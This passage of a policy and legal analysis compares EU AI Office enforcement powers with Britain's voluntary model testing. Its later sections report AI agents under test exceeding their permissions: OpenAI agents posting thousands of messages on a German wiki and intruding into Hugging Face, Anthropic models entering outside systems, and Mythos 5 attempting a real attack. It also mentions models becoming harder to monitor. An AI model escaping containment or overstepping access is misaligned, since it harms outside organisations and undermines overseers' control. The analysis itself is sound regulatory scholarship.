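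The AI Act gives the power to evaluate models to the Commission, and ENISA is a separate agency, so The Next Web exaggerated in calling ENISA's access one of the first clear examples of the Act at work. Regnier attributed the access to "constructive engagement", which sounds much more like an agreement than an order.

American export controls fully explain why foreign customers lost access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 from 12 to 30 June, and they also delayed the talks with ENISA. They explain less well why AISI did not get to test Mythos 5.1 in September, because AISI had tested Mythos 5 even though Anthropic limited both models to American organisations. The public evidence does not show whether US officials insisted on excluding AISI, which would reveal little about Anthropic's attitude to Britain, or Anthropic made the choice itself, which would mean it had become less willing to cooperate.

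Commercial interests probably mattered too, since OpenAI could present itself as the more cooperative supplier while European politicians were criticising its rival. Anthropic gave up sales by restricting Mythos, which suggests its security concerns were real, but it still decided for itself which organisations were trustworthy. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, told Politico he was concerned that companies, not regulators, were deciding how to handle such risks.

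The Mythos episode shows that a developer can work closely with AISI for years and still leave it out of a release, and that the EU can get access by negotiation without using its legal powers. It does not show how developers in general treat the EU and UK regimes, because it involves one company's decisions about one unusually dangerous family of models. The reports of Anthropic's refusals also rely largely on unnamed sources.

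### What voluntary access is worth

Under voluntary testing, Britain got early information in April but had no remedy in September. The British public used Fable 5.1 for about two months even though AISI had not tested it before launch. AISI's return for the 5.2 release may be partly due to British officials' threat to legislate for transparency, but Anthropic could also have resumed testing once it was satisfied with the security arrangements.

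An institute that needs a company's permission has a reason to avoid embarrassing it, but AISI's published work suggests that it has resisted this pressure so far. It published its criticism of Astra three days after reports that it might lose access to OpenAI's next model, and on 23 October it published an investigation into why Mythos 5 had attempted a real attack during its July tests. A less confident institute might have kept both findings private, and outsiders would not have known.

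A British statute would reduce this dependence on the companies but not on Washington. CEPS, a Brussels think tank, complained that the EU had spent weeks asking a private company for access, and that the US government had then shown it could end such access overnight. If Britain or the EU had ordered Anthropic to hand over Mythos 5 on 13 June, the company would have had to break either that order or the American one. Anthropic disagreed with the American order but announced its compliance the day it arrived. No Commission demand for a model has yet conflicted with American law, so it is not known how a developer would respond.

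## How the EU AI Office can enforce the rules, and what it has done

The AI Office has been able to enforce the duties of model providers since 2 August 2026. Its powers range from informal talks to fines and the withdrawal of a model. In the first four months, the only formal power it is publicly known to have used is the request for information.

Articles 88 to 94 and Article 101 of the AI Act set out these powers. The detailed procedures are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which the Commission adopted under the Act on 20 July. The regulation took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), so the Office had these powers for eight days without it.

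### From talks to compelled access

| Step | When the Commission can take it | If the provider refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Informal talks or a "structured dialogue" | At any time; a structured dialogue can come before any of the requests below | No direct penalty, but a formal request may follow |
| Request for information (Article 91) | To check whether the provider complies | Fine |
| Evaluation of the model (Article 92) | If the information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk | Fine |
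| Request for measures (Article 93) | Where "necessary and appropriate" | Fine |
| Interim order (Regulation 2026/1755) | If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and an apparent breach | Unclear, because Article 101 does not mention interim orders |

The Commission has held informal talks with providers since 2025 and planned to intensify them after August, according to its FAQ *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. A formal inquiry can start when, for example, the scientific panel alerts the Office to a systemic risk or a company that builds on a model complains about its provider.

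Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, a request for information must set a deadline and warn the provider about fines for a wrong or misleading answer. The provider's lawyers can reply on its behalf, but the provider remains responsible for what they write. Model providers must answer every request. But according to Mondaq, providers of AI systems under the Office's supervision can ignore a request unless the Commission has issued it by formal decision.

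If the provider's answers do not show whether it complies, the Office can evaluate the model itself, after consulting the AI Board of member state representatives. Article 92 of the AI Act also allows the Office to evaluate a model with systemic risk to investigate that risk, even if it suspects no breach.

When the Commission demands access, it must specify the technical means and the deadline. It can ask for the source code, the weights, the servers that run the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state during a test. It can also ask for everything the developer's own employees can reach, which could include versions without the safeguards in the customer version. The developer cannot impose technical limits that would seriously hamper the evaluation.

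The Commission can require the developer to switch off logging to keep the evaluation confidential. Otherwise the developer might learn from the logs which abilities the officials were testing and adjust the model to score better.

Outside experts can carry out the evaluation for the Commission. When judging their independence, the Commission must consider any contracts they have had with a provider over at least the previous 12 months. This could exclude some of the best candidates, because the organisations with the most experience of frontier models often gained it by working with developers. Providers can object to an expert in writing.

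### Whether the Office can take a model off the market

The Commission "may request" that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it (European Commission, *Article 93*). On its own, the word "request" suggests that the provider can decline and that the Office cannot take a model off the market. WSGR Data Advisor (2026) also describes this as a power to request withdrawal.

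A provider that receives a request to withdraw a model under Article 93 has a legal reason to obey it, because Article 101 lets the Commission fine providers that fail to comply with measures requested under that article. The recitals also mention such fines, as shown in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of *Recital 169*. Articles 91 and 92 also use the verb "request" for demands that are plainly compulsory.

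However, the Commission cannot remove a model from the market. Article 93 gives it no power to shut down servers or make internet companies block a website, so the model stays available until the provider acts. A company that valued its European sales more than the fine could keep selling. Article 101 refers to periodic penalty payments, which normally grow with each day a company fails to comply, but it sets no rate.

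Regulation 2026/1755 lets the Commission "order interim measures", including a ban on making a model available, before it opens proceedings. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests, but the Commission needs only a prima facie finding of a breach, meaning that the evidence at first sight points to one.

A developer could challenge this power in court, and the outcome is uncertain. The Act authorised the Commission to write "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for proceedings, and a ban on selling a model is arguably more than procedure. The Commission could reply that it cannot investigate effectively if the damage happens first. The Court of Justice accepted a similar argument in a 1980 competition case, Camera Care, although competition law did not mention interim measures at the time.

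Article 93 also treats the safety duties differently from the basic ones. The Commission can ask a provider to comply with Article 53, on documentation and copyright, without evaluating the model. It can ask for measures to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. It would therefore usually have to test a model before asking the company to change the model's safeguards, though it could still fine the company for breaching its safety duties under Article 55 without an evaluation.

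The provider of a model with systemic risk can avoid much of this by offering, during a structured dialogue, commitments to reduce the risk. The Commission can then make these commitments binding and end the case. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this with EU competition law, under which companies often settle without a finding that they broke the rules.

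### Models that anyone can download

A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can withdraw it from Europe quickly by closing European accounts. When the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two models in June 2026, the company disabled both models for all customers.

A request to withdraw downloadable weights would achieve much less. If 40,000 people and companies in the EU had already downloaded a model, its developer could delete the files from its own pages, block European visitors and change the licence for future versions. It could not delete the copies already downloaded, and other people could put theirs online again.

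The Commission could do little about those copies, because Article 93 applies only to providers. A bank in Frankfurt that runs the model on its own computers is not the model's provider, and neither is a repository that hosts somebody else's files. The Act defines "withdrawal" and "recall" for AI systems but not for models, so a provider could dispute how much effort the Commission can expect of it. National authorities could act against some products that contain the model, but only if the products broke the rules for AI systems.

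The interim order is the most useful of these powers for downloadable models because it could stop a European release before copies spread. The developer could still publish the weights elsewhere, and Europeans could download them from an American website. The Commission's best chance is therefore to persuade the developer not to publish the weights anywhere, which an order limited to the EU market cannot require.

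### The size of a fine

The maximum fine under the European Commission's *Article 101* is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies when turnover is above €500 million.

| Worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| €20 million | €600,000 | €15 million |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million |
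| €60 billion | €1.8 billion | €1.8 billion |

The fixed maximum of €15 million could be much harder on a small company than 3% of turnover is on a large one. A company with a turnover of €20 million could be fined up to three quarters of a year's sales, and Article 101 sets no lower maximum for small businesses. Christoph calculates that Alphabet's maximum would be more than €9 billion. The Commission must keep fines proportionate, however, so it would be unlikely to go near the maximum for a late training summary.

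The same maximum fine applies to breaking the Act's rules, refusing information, refusing access to a model and ignoring a requested measure. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% of turnover for failures involving information or access, but the text of Article 101 does not. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, pointed out in The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that a company can be fined for obstruction alone. A developer that refused a test to hide a weakness would therefore risk the same maximum fine as one that admitted the weakness.

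Article 101 leaves some doubt about whose turnover counts. OpenAI and Anthropic both name an Irish subsidiary as the provider of their models in Europe. If a group has a turnover of €60 billion, of which its Irish subsidiary records €8 billion, the maximum fine is €1.8 billion based on the group's turnover but only €240 million based on the subsidiary's. EU competition law normally counts the whole group, and the Commission would probably argue for the same approach. But Article 101 refers only to providers and "their" turnover, so a company would have a reason to contest it.

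The Commission can fine companies only for intentional or negligent conduct. It must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, and any promises the company made under the Code of Practice or during a structured dialogue. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

### How a case would run

The Commission can request information, test a model and ask for measures before it formally opens proceedings. Opening proceedings means it is considering a fine. It must then send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages, excluding annexes of evidence. The Commission can ignore anything that arrives late, but the company can ask for more time before the deadline.

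The company can see the Commission's file only after it receives the preliminary findings. It gets every document that the findings mention, with other companies' business secrets blacked out. Only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally see the whole file without redactions, and they cannot show it to their client. This could make the defence harder in a case about an AI model, because the people who best understand the model usually work for the developer.

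The 21-day minimum is short for a complicated safety case, but the whole process is unlikely to be quick because the Commission has no deadline for its findings or its decision. It has five years from the day the breach ended to impose a fine, and almost any formal step restarts that period. If a breach ended in March 2027 and the Commission asked for documents in March 2031, it would have until March 2036. A further request could extend that only to March 2037, because the total cannot exceed ten years. Time spent in the Court of Justice does not count.

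The Commission can reopen a closed case, for example if the company breaks its promises or the model's systemic risks change significantly. A developer that settled a case over one version of a model could therefore face it again after an upgrade.

### The requests of August 2026

The Commission first used its powers within 24 days, by sending AI companies requests for information. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, but Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on the afternoon of 26 August that a Commission spokesman had confirmed them. They must therefore have gone out by then, though the Commission does not appear to have published the exact day. Mondaq's date may come from a LinkedIn post by the Commission's Henna Virkkunen, which Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026)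 places on the weekend of 29 and 30 August.

Some of the requests concerned safety and security and went to selected developers of the most advanced models. The Commission asked how they prevent people or other AI systems from stealing a model, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). It also asked what access they give outside evaluators, whether they act on the evaluators' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Virkkunen said some providers did not receive these questions because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them.

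The questions concern some of the weaker parts of the Code of Practice. A signatory chooses its own evaluators and can skip outside evaluation if it finds nobody suitable, so the AI Office needs to know what the evaluators could see and whether the company listened to them.

The other requests went to companies that had not published a summary of their training content and had not taken part in informal talks. These companies had to supply the summary and explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. Mondaq and Nemko Digital count more than 30 companies in this group alone, but the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, gave the same figure for both subjects combined.

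Publishing a training data summary does not seem very difficult. In March 2026, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz) assessed five published summaries, mostly from open-source developers. Four passed, and the one for Microsoft's Phi model failed. The paper found no summaries from OpenAI, Google or xAI. A large developer that had still not published a summary may have avoided one of the August letters because it was already talking to the Office.

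The letters are therefore evidence that the Act's duties did not produce full compliance on their own. For a year, companies had a clear duty to publish a summary, but the Commission could not fine them, and many published nothing. Some of these may have had only older models, which do not have to comply until August 2027. The number of companies that published a summary after the letters arrived would be a good measure of what the new powers add, but it is not yet known.

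TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA* reported in Italian that Regnier refused to name the recipients and called the letters "simple requests for information." In October, Virkkunen disclosed that the Commission had sent binding requests to several Chinese firms, and to OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents attacked outside companies, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). The Chinese firms' replies will be informative because some of them earn little in Europe and so have less to lose by ignoring the Commission.

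Answering a request takes a company little more than staff time, so requests show only that the Commission is willing to start enforcing the rules. Christoph compares the AI Act with the Digital Services Act, under which the Commission opened proceedings against X within months but fined nobody in the first year. He thinks those early cases still made the platforms take the law more seriously. The AI Office seems to be moving at a similar pace, with proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly planned four months after its powers began.

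### Staff

The AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, a Commission official told Soares. Of these, 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. Virkkunen had recently put the safety unit at more than 40 people and told an MEP that most of them had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigns for stronger enforcement, said about 35 people worked on enforcement.

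The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. If it got all of them and assigned them to the compliance and safety units, those units would have about 110 people. According to Christoph, the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone. Some of the units' staff will also be needed for the Office's new responsibility for systems such as ChatGPT.

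Touzet wants the Office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. The August letters went to a much wider group, but officials can check a training summary fairly quickly because it is either on the company's website or missing. Evaluating a frontier model takes scarce specialists and secure equipment. The Commission is building its own test environments for these evaluations, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

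### Collecting a fine from a company abroad

Under the EU's founding treaties, a Commission decision imposing a fine is enforceable in every member state much like a national court judgment. If a company does not pay, the Commission can ask the authorities in Ireland or Germany, for example, to seize its bank accounts and other property there. The authorities may also be able to seize money that European customers owe the company. These measures would be enough to collect a fine from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which have European subsidiaries and many European customers.

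A developer with no office, bank account or paying customers in the EU could refuse to pay a fine. The Commission would then need a foreign court's help to collect it, and 4chan's case suggested that it could not count on getting that help in the United States.

The Commission has five years to collect a fine once the decision is final, and each attempt to collect it restarts the period. A developer that ignored a fine in 2028 and opened an office in Munich in 2031 could still owe the money. This gives a start-up that hopes to sell in Europe later a reason to pay, but it matters little to a company with no plans there.

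A developer that defied the Commission could also lose its European customers. If it clearly excluded the EU in response, any European firm that still sold a product containing the model would become the provider, and the Commission could fine that firm and collect the money from its property. If the developer did not exclude the EU, it would remain the provider, and the Commission could not collect a fine from it.

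### American tariff threats

In July 2026, shortly before the AI Office's powers began, the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, its competition law for the largest online platforms. Soares reported that President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". The Next Web reported that he also threatened "substantial" tariffs.

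A tariff on cars or machinery would hurt European manufacturers that have nothing to do with AI, and their governments might then ask the Commission to go easy on an American developer. The stakes would also be higher than in July, because the maximum fine for Alphabet under the AI Act is about ten times what Google had to pay.

Trump's threats have not stopped the Commission so far. It sent its first requests about a month later, to companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, which makes it harder to claim that it singled out Americans. The threats also did not persuade Google to resist the decision entirely. According to etailment, Google changed its search results in September so that they no longer favoured its own services. Like most frontier developers, it has a large European business to protect.

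Requests for information reveal little about whether the Commission will resist pressure, however, because they do not cost an American company any money. The pressure is more likely to affect how a case ends. If OpenAI or Anthropic offered to change its testing, the Commission could make the offer binding and avoid a fine, which would give Trump less to object to. Organisations including SaferAI fear that the Commission will be too cautious, and wrote to it before August that the regime's credibility depended on using penalties where appropriate. Touzet expected the first three to six months to shape enforcement for years.

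The US government may also object less to enforcement over safety than to enforcement over competition. The July fine concerned how Google treats its rivals, whereas a case against a developer whose agents attacked American companies would protect some American firms. The US government had itself suspended two Anthropic models in June on national security grounds. It might still resent a European regulator giving orders to an American laboratory, particularly if the Commission demanded access to a model's weights.

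### The same facts in Britain

Suppose an American developer sells the same chatbot in Paris and London. It has published no training summary and refuses to let officials test a version without safeguards. New research then suggests the model could help an amateur make a toxin.

| What officials want | The AI Office | UK authorities |
|---|---|---|
| A summary of the training content | Can demand it and fine the company | Cannot demand one; the Information Commissioner can ask about personal data |
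| A version without safeguards | Can demand it by a deadline and fine a refusal | AISI can ask |
| Restrictions on the model | Can request them and fine a refusal, and may be able to issue an interim order | No power on grounds of the model's safety |
| A penalty | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | None for these facts |

Two older British laws allow higher maximum fines than the AI Act sets for model providers. The limit is the higher of £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover under data protection law, and the higher of £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover under the Online Safety Act. Neither law would apply if a developer refused to let AISI test a model, and neither was written to address dangerous model abilities.

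British ministers could still pressure the company through public criticism, government contracts or the threat of a bill. AISI has been testing for longer than the AI Office, so it would also be better prepared to understand the research. If the developer had given AISI early access, British officials might have found the problem before the researchers did.

If the Commission made the developer withdraw the model from the EU, the developer could still sell it in the UK. British officials would want to know what the Commission had found, but Regulation 2026/1755 restricts disclosure of business secrets in the Commission's files, so they would probably have to ask the developer.

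## Whether the AI Act covers models still being tested

The Commission's first formal proceedings under the AI Act may concern incidents during testing. In 2026, models that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing entered the systems of outside organisations, including Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. Several lawyers think this exemption puts the incidents beyond the Commission's authority, but the Commission disagrees.

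### The victims, and when the Commission heard

| Incident | First public account | Is the victim in the EU? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents take over a German wiki, from May | 4 September | Yes |
| OpenAI's agents enter Hugging Face's systems, from 9 July | 16 July | Hugging Face is American but has many European users |
| Anthropic's models enter the systems of three organisations | 30 July | Not public |

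The wiki, a German website, is the clearest European case. OpenAI's agents had permission to read it but not to change it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). They posted about 18,000 messages on it anyway. The damage was small because the wiki was dormant.

The Hugging Face case is harder to classify because the official who cited it as affecting the EU market did not explain how. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that other customers' models and datasets were unaffected, which weakens the claim. According to the same article, Anthropic found its three cases by reviewing more than 140,000 test runs. In November, the Commission was still asking both companies whether their incidents had affected the EU.

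Commission officials told reporters on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed them before the incidents became public, according to Foo, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Hugging Face had described an attack by an autonomous agent in a blog post on 16 July, as Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) noted, and OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack later that month. The officials did not make clear whether OpenAI had informed them before the blog post or only before its own disclosure.

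The officials were speaking only about those two disclosures. In November the Commission's Henna Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She said the companies did file reports but sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. Brando Benifei, an Italian MEP, had already urged the AI Office not to "rely on corporate self-reporting", according to Euronews' *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki* (2026).

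The Commission confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had also filed a report about the wiki. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that nobody has explained which duty OpenAI was fulfilling. If OpenAI filed the report under the AI Act, it will find it harder to argue later that the Act did not cover the agents. It would concede much less if it filed as a courtesy or under the voluntary Code of Practice.

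### The wording of the exemption

The Act contains two research exemptions. The first, in Article 2(6), covers models and systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A university could rely on it for a model built to study how language models learn, but a frontier developer would struggle to rely on it for a model it hopes to sell, because research is then not the only purpose.

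Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development on a model or system before anyone places it on the market or puts it into service. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which Article 3 defines as a temporary trial of an AI system, for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulated environment. A hospital that tried out diagnostic software on its own patients would be doing this kind of testing.

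Under Recital 97, model providers' duties should not apply to a company's own model if the company uses it purely for internal processes, those processes are not essential to providing a product or service to others, and people's rights are unaffected. The recital also states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, but it does not explain how this fits with the exemption for internal use.

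Article 55 appears to regulate the testing that Article 2(8) exempts. It requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use, and testing a model is part of developing it.

### The argument for coverage

If Article 2(8) excluded everything that happens before launch, the reference to development in Article 55 would have very little effect, and courts usually avoid interpretations that leave words without effect. The Act also calls for companies to notify the Commission of a powerful model before they launch it, and sometimes before they train it, so lawmakers clearly did not think regulation begins at launch.

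The two articles are consistent if the exemption covers experiments but not the harm they do to outsiders. A developer could train and discard dozens of experimental models without documenting each one, but if it sells frontier models in the EU, it would remain responsible for containing any dangerous models still in development. The exception for real-world testing supports this reading, since it suggests that lawmakers tolerated unregulated tests because they expected them to stay in the laboratory.

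Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told MLex (2026) that the Act cannot create a "regulatory black hole" once an experimental agent starts operating in the real world. His argument relies on the Act's purpose, to which the Court of Justice gives considerable weight.

### The argument against coverage

Article 55 binds only providers, and a company becomes one by placing a model on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes research models and prototypes that have not yet been placed on the market. On this view, Article 55 does not cover an unreleased model because the model has no provider. Article 55's mention of "development" still has an effect, because a company that launches a model must account for the risks it took while building it.

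The exception for real-world testing does not help the Commission's case either. The definition covers only deliberate trials of a system for its intended purpose. OpenAI's agent intruded on Hugging Face's servers by accident, so the intrusion was not such a trial, even though it happened on the internet.

Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, concludes that the incident probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules because of Article 2(8). The competition lawyer Stijn Huijts, in *Pacing Frontier AI Models*, reaches a similar view of internal research models and tests before launch. Neither thinks this is a good result. Huijts describes a gap in the EU's protection, so sympathy with the developers does not explain his reading.

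The two sides disagree most about whether the Act regulates companies or models. If selling one frontier model makes a company answerable for its whole research programme, OpenAI's tests are covered. If the duties apply to each model separately, the Commission has to show that the tested model was already on the EU market. The definitions favour the model-by-model reading, while the best evidence for the company-wide reading is the duty to address risks from development.

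### Three cases

#### A model that the company never releases

Suppose a California lab trains a model to study how AI systems deceive people, and never offers it to anyone. During a test, the model gains access to a Rotterdam shipping company's server.

The argument against coverage is strongest here. The laboratory has not supplied the model to anyone, so it is not the model's provider. Supporters of coverage would have to argue that the escape turned the test into a real-world test. The German wiki would suit that argument better than Rotterdam, because OpenAI had chosen to let its agents visit a live website, and they then exceeded their permission. Even if the laboratory lost the exemption, the Commission would still need a rule that applied to a model nobody had marketed.

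An agent counts as an AI system, but the Act's rule on output used in the EU would not help much, because the shipping company was harmed by the agent's output and did not use it. Other EU law would still apply, as Article 2(8) expressly requires, so a Dutch regulator could investigate if the model had copied the crew's personal data.

Developers eventually release most of the models they test. If the laboratory changed its mind and launched the model in the EU three months later, it would need a risk assessment, and an assessment that omitted the Rotterdam incident would be inadequate. The Commission could then take action over the inadequate assessment without deciding whether the AI Act covered the test itself.

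#### A released model in a new test

The argument for coverage is strongest when the model is already on the market. Article 2(8) exempts testing before a model is placed on the market, so it does not cover further tests of the same model. The Commission's guidelines support this argument because they treat later changes as development of the same model unless the company does a new large pre-training run.

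This may be what happened at Hugging Face. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* says that one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already available in Europe. MLex describes the models as unreleased, and the Institute for Law & AI refers to systems not yet available to the public. Both accounts could be right if OpenAI launched Sol in Europe between the attack and the Alliance's article, or if it was testing a version that customers never received. The Commission will need to know whether Sol was on the EU market on 9 July, which OpenAI's records should show.

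OpenAI could argue that the version it tested was different from the one it sold, perhaps because the test version lacked the usual safeguards. That argument is weak if both versions came from the same pre-training run. A better argument is that Article 55 concerns systemic risks at the level of the EU, and an intrusion into one American company might not qualify. The Commission would have to show that OpenAI neglected the wider risk of models escaping control, using the attack as evidence.

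#### A model used only inside the company

Many developers use their newest models internally before selling them. Suppose an American company has an unreleased model write and check code for its chatbot, which it sells in Europe. Under the Commission's guidelines, using a model internally in a process essential to a service for others can count as placing it on the market, so this company might well have duties for the unreleased model. If the model only summarised the minutes of staff meetings, the company almost certainly would not have those duties.

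Testing fits neither example, because the company is examining the model rather than using it to make something. If the Commission argued that testing is essential to the service because no frontier product can go on sale without it, it would be treating nearly every test before launch as a market launch, which would leave Article 2(8) with hardly anything to exempt.

The Commission could also invoke the condition about people's rights. If the coding model leaked European customers' messages, the company could no longer rely on the recital's protection for internal use. But the definition of making available would remain an obstacle, because it requires a model to be supplied for distribution or use on the EU market, and a company does not obviously supply a model to itself.

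### The Commission's two explanations

In September the Commission told MLex that internal use, such as the testing by OpenAI and Anthropic, might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. In October a Commission official gave Euronews a different answer, which Punto Informatico reported in Italian. The official said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act would apply if a model got out and affected the EU market, as the official believed had happened with Hugging Face.

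When the duties begin affects what the Commission could punish. Suppose a company starts an internal test with poor containment on 1 July, and its agent escapes on 9 July. If internal use counts as placing the model on the market, the duties could apply from 1 July, and the poor containment could be a breach. If the duties start with the escape, the mistake that caused it came before the Act applied. The Commission could then consider only what the company did afterwards, such as how quickly it reported the incident and whether it fixed the problem.

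The October test also has less support in the Act than the September explanation, which at least rests on the recital about internal use. Model providers' duties begin when a model is placed on the market, not when it affects the market. The definition of systemic risk does include an impact on the EU market, but it describes which risks a provider must address and does not determine who is a provider.

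Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green MEP who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that assessing each incident separately is "not enough for legal certainty". He wants the Commission to state its interpretation as soon as possible. He thinks the Act should be enough for frontier models, but would want it updated if the exemption covers a model that breaks out of its test. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at the Irish firm William Fry, thinks the Act is inadequate for current frontier models regardless of the exemption, because the AI Office's strongest power is to impose fines.

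Lagodinsky's demand for clarity is reasonable, but the Commission has a motive to avoid meeting it. A published interpretation would give companies a definite position to challenge and might force officials to concede cases they would rather keep open. The Commission's guidelines can explain the exemption but cannot narrow it, so if the courts read Article 2(8) broadly, only Parliament and the Council could narrow it.

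The Digital Services Act, another EU law, is unlikely to fill this gap. In early September, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under this law, which brings duties to assess the service's risks. But Huijts notes that the law has limited application to a model that is an internal system and not part of the regulated service.

### The requests for information

Accounts of the Commission's requests differ on dates, apparently because it questioned the companies twice. In an interview published in Rhein-Zeitung on 9 October, Virkkunen named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the two companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but that the AI Office found these insufficient. The requests Virkkunen described that month covered the same general subjects as the August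 letters, including whether models run in environments they cannot leave.

Also on 9 October, Virkkunen called a special meeting of the Scientific Panel. The panel, whose members include Yoshua Bengio, discussed loss of control of models, whether people can still monitor them, and AI systems that improve themselves, according to the European Commission. Its experts then contributed questions for OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

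Virkkunen said in Lisbon that the Commission sent its questions about the incidents on Friday 6 November, after the companies had answered its general questions. Bloomberg dates them to October, perhaps treating both rounds as one. The Commission asked the companies to report every containment breach by a model, say whether the EU was affected, and explain what they had since changed in their risk assessments and security. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

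The French technology site KultureGeek reports in *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* that the companies replied on 24 November. No other outlet appears to have published that date, but it fits the Commission's statement in early December that it had received the replies and was assessing them.

Both companies answered without publicly contesting the Commission's right to ask. This shows little about their view of the exemption, because a company can supply information while reserving its legal arguments, and refusing could lead to a fine.

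### The planned proceedings

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January. Its sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That theory relies on the duty in Article 55 to address risks from development, so it would put the exemption directly at issue. The Commission had not opened proceedings as of 6 December (Stanciuc 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

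The companies could also defend themselves on a second ground, timing. The wiki incident, the attack on Hugging Face and the three cases that Anthropic disclosed in July all happened before 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine model providers. The duties had applied for almost a year by then, but the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids a heavier penalty than the one in force at the time of an offence. OpenAI and Anthropic could argue that no fine was in force. The Commission could reply that lawmakers had published the date in advance, but it would have a stronger case against failures that continued after 2 August.

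The Commission may have such a case without relying on the tests. Both companies sell frontier models in the EU, and each of those models needs a current risk assessment. If a company learned in July that its agents sometimes leave their test environments, but by October had not considered whether the models it sells could do the same, the Commission could pursue that gap in the risk assessment, using the summer's incidents as evidence. Article 2(8) would then be irrelevant. The Commission's November question about changes to risk assessments would help it build that case. An investigation limited to marketed models would be easier to defend in court, but it would not establish whether the Act covers research.

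Uuk reports that in November the Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain wrote to EU leaders, joined by two MEPs and researchers including Stuart Russell. They asked for the Commission's information requests to lead to evaluations, removal from the market and fines where needed. They also want the EU to be able to check companies' claims for itself. The incidents strengthen the case for such checks, because the Commission's account of what happened inside the tests depends largely on the companies that ran them.

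### The same incidents in Britain

The UK has no frontier AI law, so it has no research exemption from one. British authorities would have the same powers over an unreleased model as over one on sale, and few of those powers would suit these incidents.

Had the wiki been British, the Information Commissioner could have investigated only if the agents had gathered personal data, and prosecutors would have struggled to prove that anyone at OpenAI had the knowledge the offence requires. The Online Safety Act puts duties on the people who run a website where users post, so it would have regulated the wiki's operators, who were the victims. No British official could have required OpenAI to explain its containment or reassess its models.

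Britain's AISI did not have to decide whether a model was on the market before examining it. This is an advantage over the AI Office at the stage where the EU's authority is most doubtful, but it lasts only while the developer agrees to the examination. AISI also published its investigation of the attack that Mythos 5 attempted during the institute's tests, while the Commission has made less public about the replies it received.

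British politicians responded mainly with questions and threats to legislate, and no British authority appears to have made a formal legal demand of either company over the incidents. The US Federal Trade Commission had subpoenaed both companies by mid-October for records on AI safety incidents, according to *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026). OpenAI promised to "engage constructively". Virkkunen said several American states were also investigating.
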